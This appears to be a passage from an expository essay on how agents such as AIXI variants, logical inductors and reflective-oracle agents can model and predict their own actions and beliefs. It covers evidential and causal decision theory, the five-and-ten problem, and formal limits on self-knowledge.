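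Here $\pi(a_{1:t} \,\|\, e_{<t})$ is the probability that a policy produces these actions when it receives these percepts, and $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ is the probability that an environment produces these percepts when it receives these actions. To predict its next percept, the agent divides the probability of the history including that percept by the probability of the history up to but not including it. The first bracket is the same in both probabilities, so it cancels. The second bracket matches AIXI's mixture of environments, up to a constant factor. So the agent can have beliefs about itself and still predict its environment much as AIXI does.

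The robot could even discover from experience that its choices contain no information about parcels. Suppose it starts with equal weight on two hypotheses, that its choices come from an informed source and that they come from an ignorant one. An informed source finds the parcel on 90% of trips and an ignorant one on 50%. If the robot finds the parcel on five of its first ten trips, the odds in favour of the informed source fall by a factor of

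$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^5 \left(\frac{0.1}{0.5}\right)^5 \approx 0.006,$$

leaving it with a probability of about 0.6%. But the robot needs to see the results of its trips to learn this, and it needs the second hypothesis in the first place. An imitator that has only ever modelled experts may not have it.

### Is independence a special rule?

Independence is a property of the agent's prior, so the agent still updates by Bayes' rule alone. The robot could make the same assumption about robot 8, that its policy is independent of where the obstacles are. Robot 8's turn would still be evidence of an obstacle, because our robot doesn't know what robot 8 saw. Our robot's own turn is not evidence, because every input to its steering program is already in its history.

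The same reasoning shows when the assumption fails. Suppose an engineer connects a smoke sensor to the robot's steering program but not to its belief system. The steering program turns left 90% of the time when there is smoke and 10% of the time when there isn't. If the robot's probability of smoke was 1%, a left turn should raise it to

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.1} \approx 8\%.$$

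A robot that treats every turn as an intervention would ignore this evidence. People may be in a similar position when they find themselves ducking before they know why. Conditioning with an accurate self-model gives the right answer both here and in the parcel example, while intervention gives it only in the parcel example. I think this is a good argument for treating conditioning as the basic rule and intervention as a shortcut for agents whose beliefs are based on everything their choices are based on.

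Independence also fails if the environment contains other agents with the same program. Meulemans and colleagues argue that such similarities are common, because agents may share a designer or arrive at the same solution to a problem. They also prove that the standard prior favoring simple hypotheses never makes policy and environment fully independent. If a policy takes 100 bits to write down, two copies of it take little more than 100 bits, while two unrelated policies of that length take 200. The prior therefore gives more weight to a universe with copies. An agent that applies this prior to the whole world will expect some connection between itself and its surroundings, so a designer who wants independence has to build it in.

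### One distribution for actions and percepts

If the designer leaves out independence, the result is Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI, which uses a single universal distribution for the whole sequence of actions and percepts. It predicts what will follow an action by conditioning on that action. A hypothesis can therefore gain weight by predicting the agent's actions well, even if it predicts percepts no better than other hypotheses do.

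Wyeth and Hutter test this in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and the environment returns the same number. AIXI learns to predict this environment whatever actions it takes. Suppose the program that copies the action has a prior weight of 1/1024. That program predicts every percept perfectly, so the probability AIXI gives to the full sequence of percepts never falls below 1/1024. Whenever AIXI gives the correct next percept a probability of one half or less, the probability of the sequence at least halves, so this can happen at most ten times.

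Joint AIXI lacks this guarantee because its hypotheses must also predict the actions. Wyeth and Hutter use an earlier theorem about universal prediction to show that, for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's confidence that the percept will match the action keeps falling short of certainty by more than some fixed amount, however long the sequence runs. No computer program could generate such a sequence. They consider this worst case because joint AIXI's own choices, like AIXI's, are too complex for any of its hypotheses to describe, so the usual theorems don't apply to them.

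Normalising the probabilities can partly repair the failure. The universal distribution includes programs that stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. It might give 0.3 to a 1 and 0.1 to a 0, with the other 0.6 going to programs that have stopped. Normalisation divides each probability by the sum, 0.4, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. With this change, joint AIXI's predictions converge on the truth in any deterministic environment in the class it considers, even if an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but leave the question open.

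Nobody has shown how joint AIXI behaves when it picks its own actions. It may never produce a harmful sequence, in which case it could learn perfectly well. So the theorem shows that an agent loses the guarantee AIXI has if it treats its actions as evidence, but not that the agent will fail.

Wyeth and Hutter also mention a mixture that recovers the guarantee. It keeps joint AIXI's hypotheses but uses only their predictions of percepts, and it weights each hypothesis only by how well it predicted past percepts. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's mixture does, so it also learns the copying environment. Because it ignores how well each hypothesis predicted the agent's actions, it is close to Ortega and colleagues' special rule.

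### Predicting one's own future actions

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposes an agent called Self-AIXI that learns about its own policy and its environment separately. It updates one mixture of hypotheses about the environment on percepts and another about its policy on actions, so it treats its actions as evidence only about itself.

Self-AIXI uses its self-model to reduce the planning it has to do. AIXI plans every later step, while Self-AIXI plans only its next action. For each possible action, it predicts how much reward would follow if it took that action and then behaved as it expects to, and it picks the action with the highest predicted reward. This action is at least as good as the one it would have predicted itself taking, so its record of past actions comes to include many small improvements, and it can learn to predict further ones. Catt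 and colleagues compared practical approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five test environments, and the Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in two.

Catt and colleagues also prove that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's, but the proof makes two large assumptions. Self-AIXI's own policy has to be among the policies it considers, and the agent has to be "sensible off-policy", which roughly limits how far its performance may fall short of the best possible after actions it would not normally take. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that Catt and colleagues give no example of a suitable set of policies. He thinks a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that consult it, would provide one. His more serious objection is that the second assumption nearly amounts to assuming the conclusion.

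Wyeth shows how this can fail with the example of an agent on an island that wants to get to another one. The agent is an excellent swimmer, so it should jump in and swim. But it has never been in the water, where it could also choose to sink. Suppose it values reaching the other island at 1, staying at 0.6 and drowning at 0. If it gives itself only a 50% chance of swimming once it has jumped, jumping is worth 0.5, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum.

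An agent that plans all its steps in advance doesn't have this problem, because it assumes it will carry out its plan. But this assumption can also be dangerous. Wyeth mentions a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. A robot that treats its past misbehaviour as evidence about its future actions can learn to stay out. Wyeth suspects an agent can't avoid a trade-off between trusting itself to follow a plan and noticing that it sometimes doesn't.

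His own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, plans one step ahead using a single distribution over actions and percepts. Its access to a reflective oracle makes its policy simple enough for its own hypotheses to describe, so it learns to predict its own behaviour. Nobody has proved that joint AIXI does the same. He also argues that with a reflective oracle, it makes surprisingly little difference whether an agent has a single joint distribution or separate ones for itself and its environment. Each kind of distribution gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. An agent with either prior can therefore learn what an agent with the other would have assumed, but it may need a lot of experience if the fraction is tiny.

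Wyeth tried to prove that self-reflective AIXI would act almost optimally if it put nearly all its weight on the true environment and its own policy. He later added a note that the proof is broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take, and that he doubts the theorem is true as stated.

The agents differ mainly in whether they model themselves and whether that model can affect their beliefs about the world:

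| Agent | Beliefs about its own actions | Can an action change its beliefs about its environment? |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | None | No |
| Self-AIXI | Separate from its beliefs about the environment | No |
| Joint AIXI | Part of one distribution | Yes |
| Embedded Bayesian agent | Part of its beliefs about universes | Yes, unless its prior makes the two independent |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Part of one distribution, with a reflective oracle | Yes |

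### When an action is evidence about someone else

The embedded Bayesian agents in the table are those of Meulemans and colleagues, who welcome the connection between an agent's actions and its beliefs about the world. Their agent updates its beliefs twice at each time step, first on its action and then on its percept. They prove that if the agent's prior makes policy and environment independent, it behaves exactly like an agent outside its environment, so any difference in behavior comes from beliefs that connect policy and environment.

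They measure the connection by comparing the weight $w(\pi, \nu)$ of a universe with what it would be if its policy and environment were independent:

$$S = \log \frac{w(\pi, \nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

Suppose our robot thinks that it and the robot across a junction are each equally likely to have a cautious or a bold program, with a probability of 0.4 that both are cautious and 0.4 that both are bold. If the programs were independent, each of these probabilities would be 0.25. $S$ is therefore about 0.68 bits for a matching pair and −1.32 bits for a mismatched one. If our robot finds itself driving boldly, it should expect the other to drive boldly too.

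Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with connected beliefs predict at least as well, on average, as agents with the corresponding independent beliefs. The average uses the agent's own prior, so the result assumes that the agent is right about how likely it is to meet similar agents. They acknowledge that an agent with connected beliefs may learn more slowly in universes that lack the expected similarity.

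The connection also affects what the agent chooses. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent thinks that the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability $q$. If it treats its choice as evidence, cooperating is worth $2q$ and defecting is worth

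$$q + 3(1-q) = 3 - 2q.$$

An agent that treats its choice as evidence cooperates if the probability $q$ that the other player makes the same choice is above 75%. With an exact copy, $q$ is 100%, so it cooperates. If the agent treats its choice as an intervention, that choice doesn't change the probability $p$ that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is then worth $2p$ and defecting $1 + 2p$, so it always defects.

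The first way of choosing is called evidential decision theory and the second causal decision theory. The agent's inference about its twin has the same form as the robot's inference about the parcel, but this one is sound because the same program produces both choices. A causal decision theorist can accept that her action is evidence about her twin's and still refuse to use that evidence in choosing. She might agree that if she defects, her twin has probably defected too, but deny that this is a reason to cooperate, since her choice can't affect her twin's.

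Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential approach partly because it lets agents cooperate in new ways, and partly because today's large prediction models learn conditional probabilities and can't easily represent interventions. These are good reasons to study evidential agents, but they don't settle whether such agents choose correctly.

### The five-and-ten problem

Reasoning about its own choice can also lead an agent to choose badly. In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss, an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and how the world works. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$", then takes the bill with the higher payoff in that statement.

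Consider the statement $C$: "If I take the five I get 5 dollars, and if I take the ten I get 0 dollars." The agent can reason as follows:

1. If I find a proof of $C$, I will take the five, because 5 is more than 0.
2. I will then get 5 dollars, so the first half of $C$ will be true.
3. I won't have taken the ten. In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so the second half of $C$ will be true as well.
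4. So if $C$ is provable, $C$ is true.

By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if $C$ is provable, then $C$ is true" can also prove $C$. The agent therefore finds its proof and takes the five. This assumes that the search reaches $C$ before the sensible statement that the ten is worth 10 dollars. A designer might arrange the search to prevent this, but the logic itself doesn't. The agent's belief that "if I take the ten I get 0 dollars" is true in the logician's sense, because the agent doesn't take the ten.

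An agent that uses probabilities has a similar problem. If it is certain that it will take the five, the probability that it takes the ten is zero, and it can't calculate what it would get "given that I take the ten" without dividing by zero. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by requiring a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent gives every possible history a nonzero probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough. Wyeth's agent also never gives a finite history a probability of zero, though he notes that it is still unclear what happens when an action's probability becomes extremely small.

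A small example shows why this matters. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that it works properly and will almost certainly take the five, with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking the ten. It gives the remaining 0.1% to the hypothesis that it is faulty, in which case it picks either bill at random and drops it, getting nothing. If it conditions on taking the ten, the probability that it works properly is

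$$\frac{0.999 \times 0.0001}{0.999 \times 0.0001 + 0.001 \times 0.5} \approx 17\%.$$

Taking the ten then seems worth about 1.67 dollars, while taking the five seems worth almost 5. So the agent takes the five, as it expected a working agent to do, and it can keep doing so indefinitely. Meulemans and colleagues' convergence theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees accurate predictions only for what the agent actually does.

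If the agent treated taking the ten as an intervention, it would still be 99.9% sure that it was working and would value the ten at 9.99 dollars. This is a stronger case for a special rule than the parcel, because the agent's self-model could be perfectly accurate. An agent like this may really almost never take the ten unless it is faulty. But it is hard to say what intervention would mean for the first agent, which knows its own program. Its choice is the result of a fixed computation, so supposing that it takes the ten means supposing that this computation has a different result from the one it must have.

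### Whether an agent can observe its own choice

The five-and-ten problem arises from letting the agent use facts about its choice while it is still choosing. Scott Garrabrant's definition of observation, from his 2021 theory of finite factored sets, gives a precise reason to treat such facts differently from others. In the theory, every possible state of the world is a combination of independent factors, as every throw of two dice is a combination of two numbers. A variable can depend on one factor or several. Whether the first die is even depends only on that die, while the total depends on both dice. Two variables are orthogonal if they have no factor in common.

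Suppose an agent has a policy $A$, and we want to know whether it observes an event $E$. On Garrabrant's definition, it does if it meets two conditions:

1. $E$ is orthogonal to $A$, so the agent's policy has no influence on whether $E$ happens.
2. $A$ divides into a part for when $E$ happens and a part for when it doesn't. When $E$ happens, the second part makes no difference to the rest of the world, and when $E$ doesn't happen, the first part makes none.

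A robot that turns if there is an obstacle and otherwise drives straight meets both conditions. Its policy doesn't affect whether there is an obstacle. If there is one, what the robot would have done without it makes no difference.

The next step is an inference from the definition, not a claim of Garrabrant's. Let $E$ be the event that the robot turns left. Changing the robot's policy while keeping the obstacle where it is can change whether the robot turns left, so at least one of the factors that determine $A$ must also help determine $E$. This means $A$ and $E$ are not orthogonal, so the first condition fails and the robot doesn't observe its own choice. The only exception would be a turn that the robot's policy had no influence on, such as one caused by a push, and we wouldn't call that the robot's choice.

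An observation is something an agent can respond to. For example, a robot can adopt the policy "turn left if there is an obstacle", but "turn left if I turn left" gives it no guidance. This supports the view that an agent's knowledge of its present choice is not observation, at least in this sense.

The result applies only to the policy that makes the choice. If we treat the robot's afternoon policy as a separate agent, it may be able to observe a turn the robot made in the morning and respond by checking the left wheel. Strictly, this requires that no factor behind the afternoon policy also influenced the morning turn. A robot that runs the same program all day doesn't meet that condition, because the program influences both.

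## Whether an agent can learn its own beliefs as it learns other facts

A belief about one's own beliefs can change the fact it is about. The warehouse robot's estimate of whether shelf 14 is empty doesn't affect the shelf. But its estimate of its own confidence is part of the same belief system as that confidence, so a change in the estimate may also change the confidence.

A robot can usually learn its own probabilities without changing them. If a camera image makes it 70% confident of something, it stays 70% confident whatever it thinks about that figure. Problems arise when a sentence's truth depends on how probable the robot thinks it is. Let L be the sentence "The robot gives L a probability below one half." If the robot gives L 30%, then L is true, so a robot that knows its own probabilities should raise L to 100%. But at 100%, or any other probability of at least 50%, L is false,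 so the robot should lower it to 0%, which makes L true again. In the terms of Demski's fixed-point theory, $f(p)$ is 1 for every $p$ below one half and 0 for every other $p$, so $p = f(p)$ has no solution.

A second robot that can read the first robot's memory does not have this difficulty. If it finds 30% there, it can be certain that L is true. Only the second robot can settle on an answer, even though both have the same data and apply the same rule to it.

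### Doubt about computations

The robot's confidence is the output of a program, so a belief about it is a belief about a computation. Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about computations. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the 87,653rd digit of π. Suppose the digit is a 7. In logic, every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. Probability theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

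By the same argument, a perfect Bayesian that knows its own program must already be certain what the program will output, so it can't learn anything about its own beliefs. To study how an agent could learn its own beliefs, we need a theory of reasoners that are unsure what their own computations will produce.

### A market in sentences

Logical induction is such a theory. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in an imaginary stock market, which has three parts:

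- A deductive process publishes a finite list of proven statements each day and never withdraws one. On day $n$ it might publish every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most $n$ characters.
- The market sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for each sentence, every day. A share in a sentence is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 70%.
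- Traders are programs that look at the day's prices and place orders to buy or sell. The theory considers only efficient traders, whose running time on day $n$ grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$.

A trader can make money from a sentence without understanding it. Suppose a share of "φ" costs 40 cents and a share of "not not φ" costs 50 cents. The two sentences are logically equivalent, so a trader can buy a tenth of a share of "φ" for 4 cents, sell a tenth of a share of "not not φ" for 5 cents, and make a cent whether φ is true or false.

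A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. For instance, it might risk at most a dollar while its possible winnings grow to a thousand dollars, then a million, and so on. We calculate these gains and losses under every assignment of truth values that the published statements have not yet ruled out. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

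An inductor has to meet a weaker demand than the classic one, which is that nobody should be able to offer a rational person a set of bets that she is sure to lose. To meet the classic demand, she would have to know every logical fact, because a bookmaker who knew a digit of π could always take money from someone who didn't. An inductor may lose such a bet, as long as it doesn't keep losing the same way forever.

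Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this criterion. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing number of traders, each with a limited budget, into one large trader. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, so its gains over all days can't total more than a dollar.

The algorithm can find such prices because each trader's order has to change continuously with the prices. If a trader buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

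An inductor can also learn patterns long before it sees the proofs. Suppose an efficient program writes down one theorem a day, and the proofs are so long that the deductive process takes years to reach them. If the market keeps pricing these theorems at 95 cents, a trader can buy a share, wait for the proof and make 5 cents. It can repeat this forever without holding more than one unsettled share at a time. An inductor's prices can't be exploited this way, so the price on day $n$ of that day's theorem must approach 1 dollar as $n$ grows.

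### The introspection theorem

A program computes an inductor's prices, so a formal language that can describe programs can express the sentence "the price of φ on day 50 is between 60 and 80 cents". In principle, the deductive process can prove or disprove this sentence by running the program, as it could for a sentence about a program that calculates digits of π.

The introspection theorem concerns a whole series of such sentences. Let $\phi_n$ be a series of sentences that an efficient program can write down, and let $a_n$ and $b_n$ be a lower and an upper bound for each day. Let $\psi_n$ be the sentence "the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ is between $a_n$ and $b_n$". Choose a margin $\delta_n$ that shrinks towards zero. Then there is an error $\varepsilon_n$, which also shrinks towards zero, such that on every day

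$$\text{if } a_n + \delta_n < \mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) < b_n - \delta_n, \text{ then } \mathbb{P}_n(\psi_n) > 1 - \varepsilon_n,$$

$$\text{if } \mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) \text{ is below } a_n - \delta_n \text{ or above } b_n + \delta_n, \text{ then } \mathbb{P}_n(\psi_n) < \varepsilon_n.$$

Suppose the bounds are 60% and 80% and the margin is 1%. If the inductor's probability for $\phi_n$ is 70%, the inductor will be nearly certain that this probability lies between the bounds. If the probability is 85%, the inductor will be nearly certain that it lies outside them. At 79.5%, the theorem gives no guarantee, because the probability is within 1% of the upper bound.

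The theorem holds because a trader could profit from any lasting error. Suppose that $\phi_n$ costs 70 cents and $\psi_n$ only 80. The trader can determine from the price of $\phi_n$ that $\psi_n$ is true. It buys a share of $\psi_n$, waits for the deductive process to publish the result, and makes 20 cents. If errors of this size kept occurring forever, the trader's profits would grow without limit.

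The formal proof is short. Let $I_n$ be a number that is 1 when the price of $\phi_n$ is well inside the bounds, 0 when it is outside them, and something in between near the edges. The trader can use $I_n$ to decide how many shares to buy, since it changes continuously. In every consistent world,

$$I_n \times (1 - \text{truth of } \psi_n) = 0,$$

because either the price is outside the bounds or the sentence that puts it inside them is true. A general theorem about logical inductors then allows us to replace the truth of $\psi_n$ with its price, with an error that shrinks to zero. So whenever $I_n$ is 1, the price of $\psi_n$ must be close to 1.

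That general theorem applies to sentences about anything, and Garrabrant and colleagues added no special mechanism for introspection to their algorithm. Its only input from the deductive process is a series of facts about numbered statements, such as "#8517 is false", and nothing marks a statement as being about the inductor. The researchers also suggest that some statements could stand for bits in a webcam image, so that one market would learn about both logic and what the camera sees, though they leave the details to later work. A robot built this way would learn about its shelves and its own probabilities by the same process.

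The traders do have to see the prices. If a second inductor's traders couldn't see the first one's price list, they would have to work out the prices by running the first inductor's program, which takes far longer than an efficient trader is allowed. The second inductor would therefore have no guarantee of accurate beliefs about the first one's prices on the same day. So the first inductor has a form of privileged access to its own prices, through a special channel. But its traders need the price list anyway, to notice when "φ" and "not not φ" have different prices, and an engineer could copy the list to the second inductor.

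### The paradoxical sentence in the limit

For an inductor, L becomes a series of sentences, one for each day. The sentence for day $n$, $\chi_n$, is true if and only if its own price on that day is below 50 cents. Gödel's diagonal lemma guarantees that a sufficiently rich formal language contains such sentences.

If the price of $\chi_n$ were 40 cents or less on infinitely many days, the sentence would be true on each of those days, and a trader could make at least 60 cents on every share it bought. If the price were 60 cents or more on infinitely many days, the sentence would be false on those days, and a trader could sell shares that turned out to be worthless. The same argument works for 49 and 51 cents, and for any other fixed distance from 50 cents, so the price must converge to 50 cents.

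Because each trader's order must change continuously with the price, traders can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents. Suppose a trader buys $100 \times (0.5 - p)$ shares at price $p$, so it buys one share at 49 cents, none at 50, and sells one at 51. If every other trader stays out, the market can settle at exactly 50 cents. If an optimist always buys a fifth of a share, the market settles at 50.2 cents, where the two orders cancel. The sentence is then false, and the optimist loses about 10 cents. A pessimist who always sells a fifth of a share would push the price down to 49.8 cents and lose about as much, because the sentence would be true.

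The introspection theorem implies that the inductor eventually becomes almost certain that its probability for $\chi_n$ lies between 49% and 51%. It can't tell which side of 50% the probability is on, because that is the very question $\chi_n$ is about, and it gives $\chi_n$ a probability of about one half. So it learns its own belief to within any fixed margin, but never exactly.

Garrabrant and colleagues extend this result from one half to every threshold $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. In their analogy, a friend with a very precise brain scanner asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will assign this very claim a probability below 80%. As 10 a.m. approaches, any confidence that the claim is true pushes your probability up, which makes the claim false, and any confidence that it is false pushes your probability down, which makes it true. Your probability ends up so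 close to 80% that you can't guess which side of it the scanner will show. An outsider with enough computing power to calculate an inductor's exact price for such a sentence could easily tell whether the sentence is true, and would therefore know the inductor's belief better than the inductor does.

### Trust in later beliefs

An inductor can also have beliefs about what it will believe later. On average, it expects no change. If its probability for a sentence is 60% now, and it thinks that tomorrow's will be either 90% or 30%, it must consider these equally likely, since

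$$0.5 \times 90\% + 0.5 \times 30\% = 60\%.$$

The inductor's price for a sentence today approximately equals its expected price for tomorrow. If the expected price were predictably higher, a trader could profit by buying today and selling tomorrow. Like the introspection theorem, this result applies to series of sentences, with an error that shrinks over time.

The self-trust theorem goes further. Roughly, it guarantees that

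$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}(\phi \mid \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\phi) > p) \gtrsim p.$$

The inductor treats its later self as better informed. Even if it currently considers a sentence unlikely, it gives the sentence a probability of at least 95% on the supposition that it will later be more than 95% confident of it.

This theorem would be false with sharp thresholds. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when the inductor's later probability for it is below one half. If that later probability is one half or more, the sentence is certainly false, so the inductor should not defer to it. The theorem avoids this case by using a gradual threshold. The inductor assigns the sentence a probability close to zero given that the later probability is exactly one half, but about one half given that it is extremely close to one half.

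Garrabrant and colleagues note that results in mathematical logic from the 1930s rule out strong forms of self-trust for systems that rely on formal proof. An inductor avoids this limit because it trusts itself only to a high probability. The proof of self-trust applies introspection to the later day, then uses a general theorem about prices to carry the result back to the present, so again the algorithm needs no extra part.

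### How much the theorems prove

The introspection theorem guarantees that an inductor's error about its own beliefs shrinks to zero in the limit, but it doesn't give a rate. On any given day, the inductor may be wrong about a particular belief because it hasn't yet learned how a sentence about one of its prices relates to that price.

An inductor's rate of learning cannot be computed in general. Suppose we could calculate, for every sentence and every margin, a deadline by which the price must have come within that margin of 1 dollar if the sentence is provable. For any sentence, we could then search for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time. One of the searches would succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below 1 dollar. We would then have a general method for deciding what is provable, and no such method exists.

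The algorithm is also unusable in practice, since it must eventually include every efficient trader. Garrabrant and colleagues say it isn't meant for practical use. It can't decide what to think about, so a robot couldn't direct it to the one shelf that matters. The theorems prove that an ordinary learning process can lead to accurate self-knowledge, but they don't prove that a system of realistic size will achieve it.

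Someone who favours a dedicated mechanism could point to two features of the design. One is that the inductor's formal language must be able to express the inductor's own definition, though any language that can describe every program can do this. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the same theory, that they rely on the recursion theorem, which lets a program refer to its own code, and have no separate symbols for knowledge or belief.

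The requirement that traders act continuously is harder to dismiss. Garrabrant and colleagues think something like it is necessary for a market to have accurate beliefs about itself. If traders could switch abruptly from buying L to selling it at 50 cents, no price would keep them from trading. Self-reference therefore constrains the market's design, but the constraint applies to trades in every sentence, including those about π, so it isn't a special rule for facts about oneself.

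### Introspection as an axiom

Other theories simply assume that an agent knows its own mind. In 1962 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed that someone who knows something also knows that she knows it. Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, writes this as an axiom, with $K$ for "the agent knows that" or $B$ for "the agent believes that":

$$Kp \rightarrow KKp, \qquad Bp \rightarrow BBp.$$

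An agent that satisfies the axiom always knows what it believes and never has to learn it. Garrabrant and colleagues doubt that such knowledge is always desirable. A person may know something implicitly, without knowing that she knows it. The axiom also applies to its own results, so an agent that knows that 1 = 1 must also know that it knows this, and so on without end. A robot could produce any of these beliefs on request, but it couldn't store them all.

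*Introspection and Reasoning about the Beliefs of other Agents* likewise makes introspection part of the design. It calls an agent introspective if the agent can manipulate representations of its own representations. Such an agent can examine its own architecture and, by analogy, construct one for reasoning about what others believe. This reverses the order in Ryle's and Carruthers's accounts, in which people read their own minds with the abilities they use on others.

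An agent with probabilities needs a more careful axiom. If we required it to know each of its probabilities exactly, L would produce a contradiction. Paul Christiano and colleagues found a version in 2013 that avoids this, known as probabilistic reflection:

$$\text{if } a < \mathbb{P}(\phi) < b, \text{ then } \mathbb{P}(\text{"}a < \mathbb{P}(\phi) < b\text{"}) = 1.$$

An agent that satisfies this condition must give L exactly 50%. If it gave L less, it would be certain that its probability was below one half, which is what L states, so it would have to give L 100%. If it gave L more, it would be certain that L was false, so it would have to give L 0%. At 50%, the agent is certain that its probability lies between 49% and 51%, or between any closer bounds on either side of 50%, but it is not certain that its probability is exactly 50%.

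This is nearly the state that a logical inductor approaches. The inductor's introspection is only approximate, but it comes from learning. Christiano and colleagues instead required the agent's probabilities to meet the reflection condition. They used a fixed-point theorem to prove that some set of probabilities meets it, but they did not describe a process by which an agent could reach those probabilities.

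### Oracles that randomise

Two programs that try to predict each other can enter the same endless regress as the two chess players. If program A runs program B to predict its action, and B runs A to do the same, neither reaches an answer. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes this problem for games in which every player knows the others' programs.

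Reflective oracles, the hypothetical devices that some variants of AIXI consult about themselves, break this regress. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), each query is a question about whether a program $M$ outputs 1 with a probability above a given value $p$. If $M$ always outputs 0 or 1, the oracle answers "yes" when $M$'s probability of outputting 1 is above $p$ and "no" when it is below. When the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

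A program can ask an oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would answer "yes" and the program would output 0. If it were below one half, the oracle would answer "no" and the program would output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly one half, and the oracle must answer "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability. *Reflective Oracles* proves that there is an oracle that answers every query consistently in this way.

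A reflective oracle gives a program immediate knowledge of its own tendencies, while a logical inductor has to learn its own. Yet both give one half for a self-defeating question. The inductor does so because its traders can't find a profitable bet, and the oracle does so because its definition lets it answer randomly only where a definite answer would be wrong.

### Limits for every mechanism

A robot can contain its own code. The trick, which programmers call quining, also works in English:

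> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

A quine is an instruction that, when followed, prints itself. Demski and Garrabrant use quining in the five-and-ten problem, where the agent's program and the universe's program refer to each other. A program's text is fixed and may be short, so a copy can take up little room.

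A robot can store its own program and work out parts of its state when it needs them. But it can't track its whole state while it does something else, because a complete running model of itself would have to be as big as the robot.

A program cannot reliably predict its own actions before it takes them. Suppose a robot's program contained a routine that always predicted which way the robot would turn. An engineer could add a line that makes the robot turn the opposite way from the prediction, and the routine would then be wrong. Simulation doesn't help, because the simulated robot would have to run the routine too, and so would the robot inside that simulation. A separate, faster computer could predict the turn correctly, as long as the robot didn't receive the prediction.

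The philosopher of physics Thomas Breuer proved a related limit on measurement in 1995, showing that an observer inside a system can't distinguish all the present states of that system. The observer has to record its result in its own state, and several states of the whole system will include the same observer state but differ elsewhere. If the robot could be in only four states and the warehouse door could be open or closed independently of them, the whole system would have eight states, but the robot could record at most four results. An observer outside the warehouse could distinguish all eight. Breuer's theorem still allows the observer inside to know some features of the system, such as whether the door is open.

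David Wolpert proved a more general result in 2008 about "inference devices", which are anything that answers questions about the world, whether by observation, prediction or memory. No device can correctly answer "Is your answer to this question no?", whatever its computing power or the laws of physics. Wolpert also showed that two devices can't each reliably infer the other's answers if someone can choose their questions independently. For example, if the first device has to give the same answer as the second, and the second has to give the opposite answer to the first, at least one will fail.

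Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, found a limit on what an agent can know about its own truthfulness. His agents know all tautologies, draw the logical consequences of what they know, and know only truths. A computer could list everything such an agent knows. Alexander ranks the agents by the largest ordinals they can name. Ordinals extend the counting numbers past infinity. A program can name an ordinal by printing names of smaller ones, so a program that prints a name for every counting number names the first infinite ordinal.

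Suppose that agent A knows a program that lists everything agent B knows, and also knows that B is truthful. A can then write a program that prints every ordinal name B knows to be valid. This program itself names an ordinal larger than any of those, so A can name a larger ordinal than B can. If A and B were the same agent, it would have named an ordinal larger than any it could name, which is a contradiction. So no such agent can know both its own program and its own truthfulness. An inductor can come close to knowing both because it trusts itself only approximately.

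### A difference in what the beliefs are about

A dedicated mechanism would face these limits too, so they are no argument for one. A monitor that copied the robot's probabilities into its beliefs would still have no stable answer to L, and a monitor inside the robot would still use some of the robot's memory.

Many of the limits on self-knowledge also apply to knowledge of other things. Suppose another robot across a junction reads our robot's prediction of what it will do and then does the opposite. Our robot can't predict the other robot correctly, for the same reason that it can't find a stable answer to L. Wolpert's result about pairs of devices is a general version of this. The shortage of memory isn't specific to self-knowledge either, since it depends only on size. L is difficult because the belief affects its own subject, and most beliefs about oneself don't do this to any important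 degree. A logical inductor could learn the robot's confidence about shelf 14, for example, as it learns any other fact.

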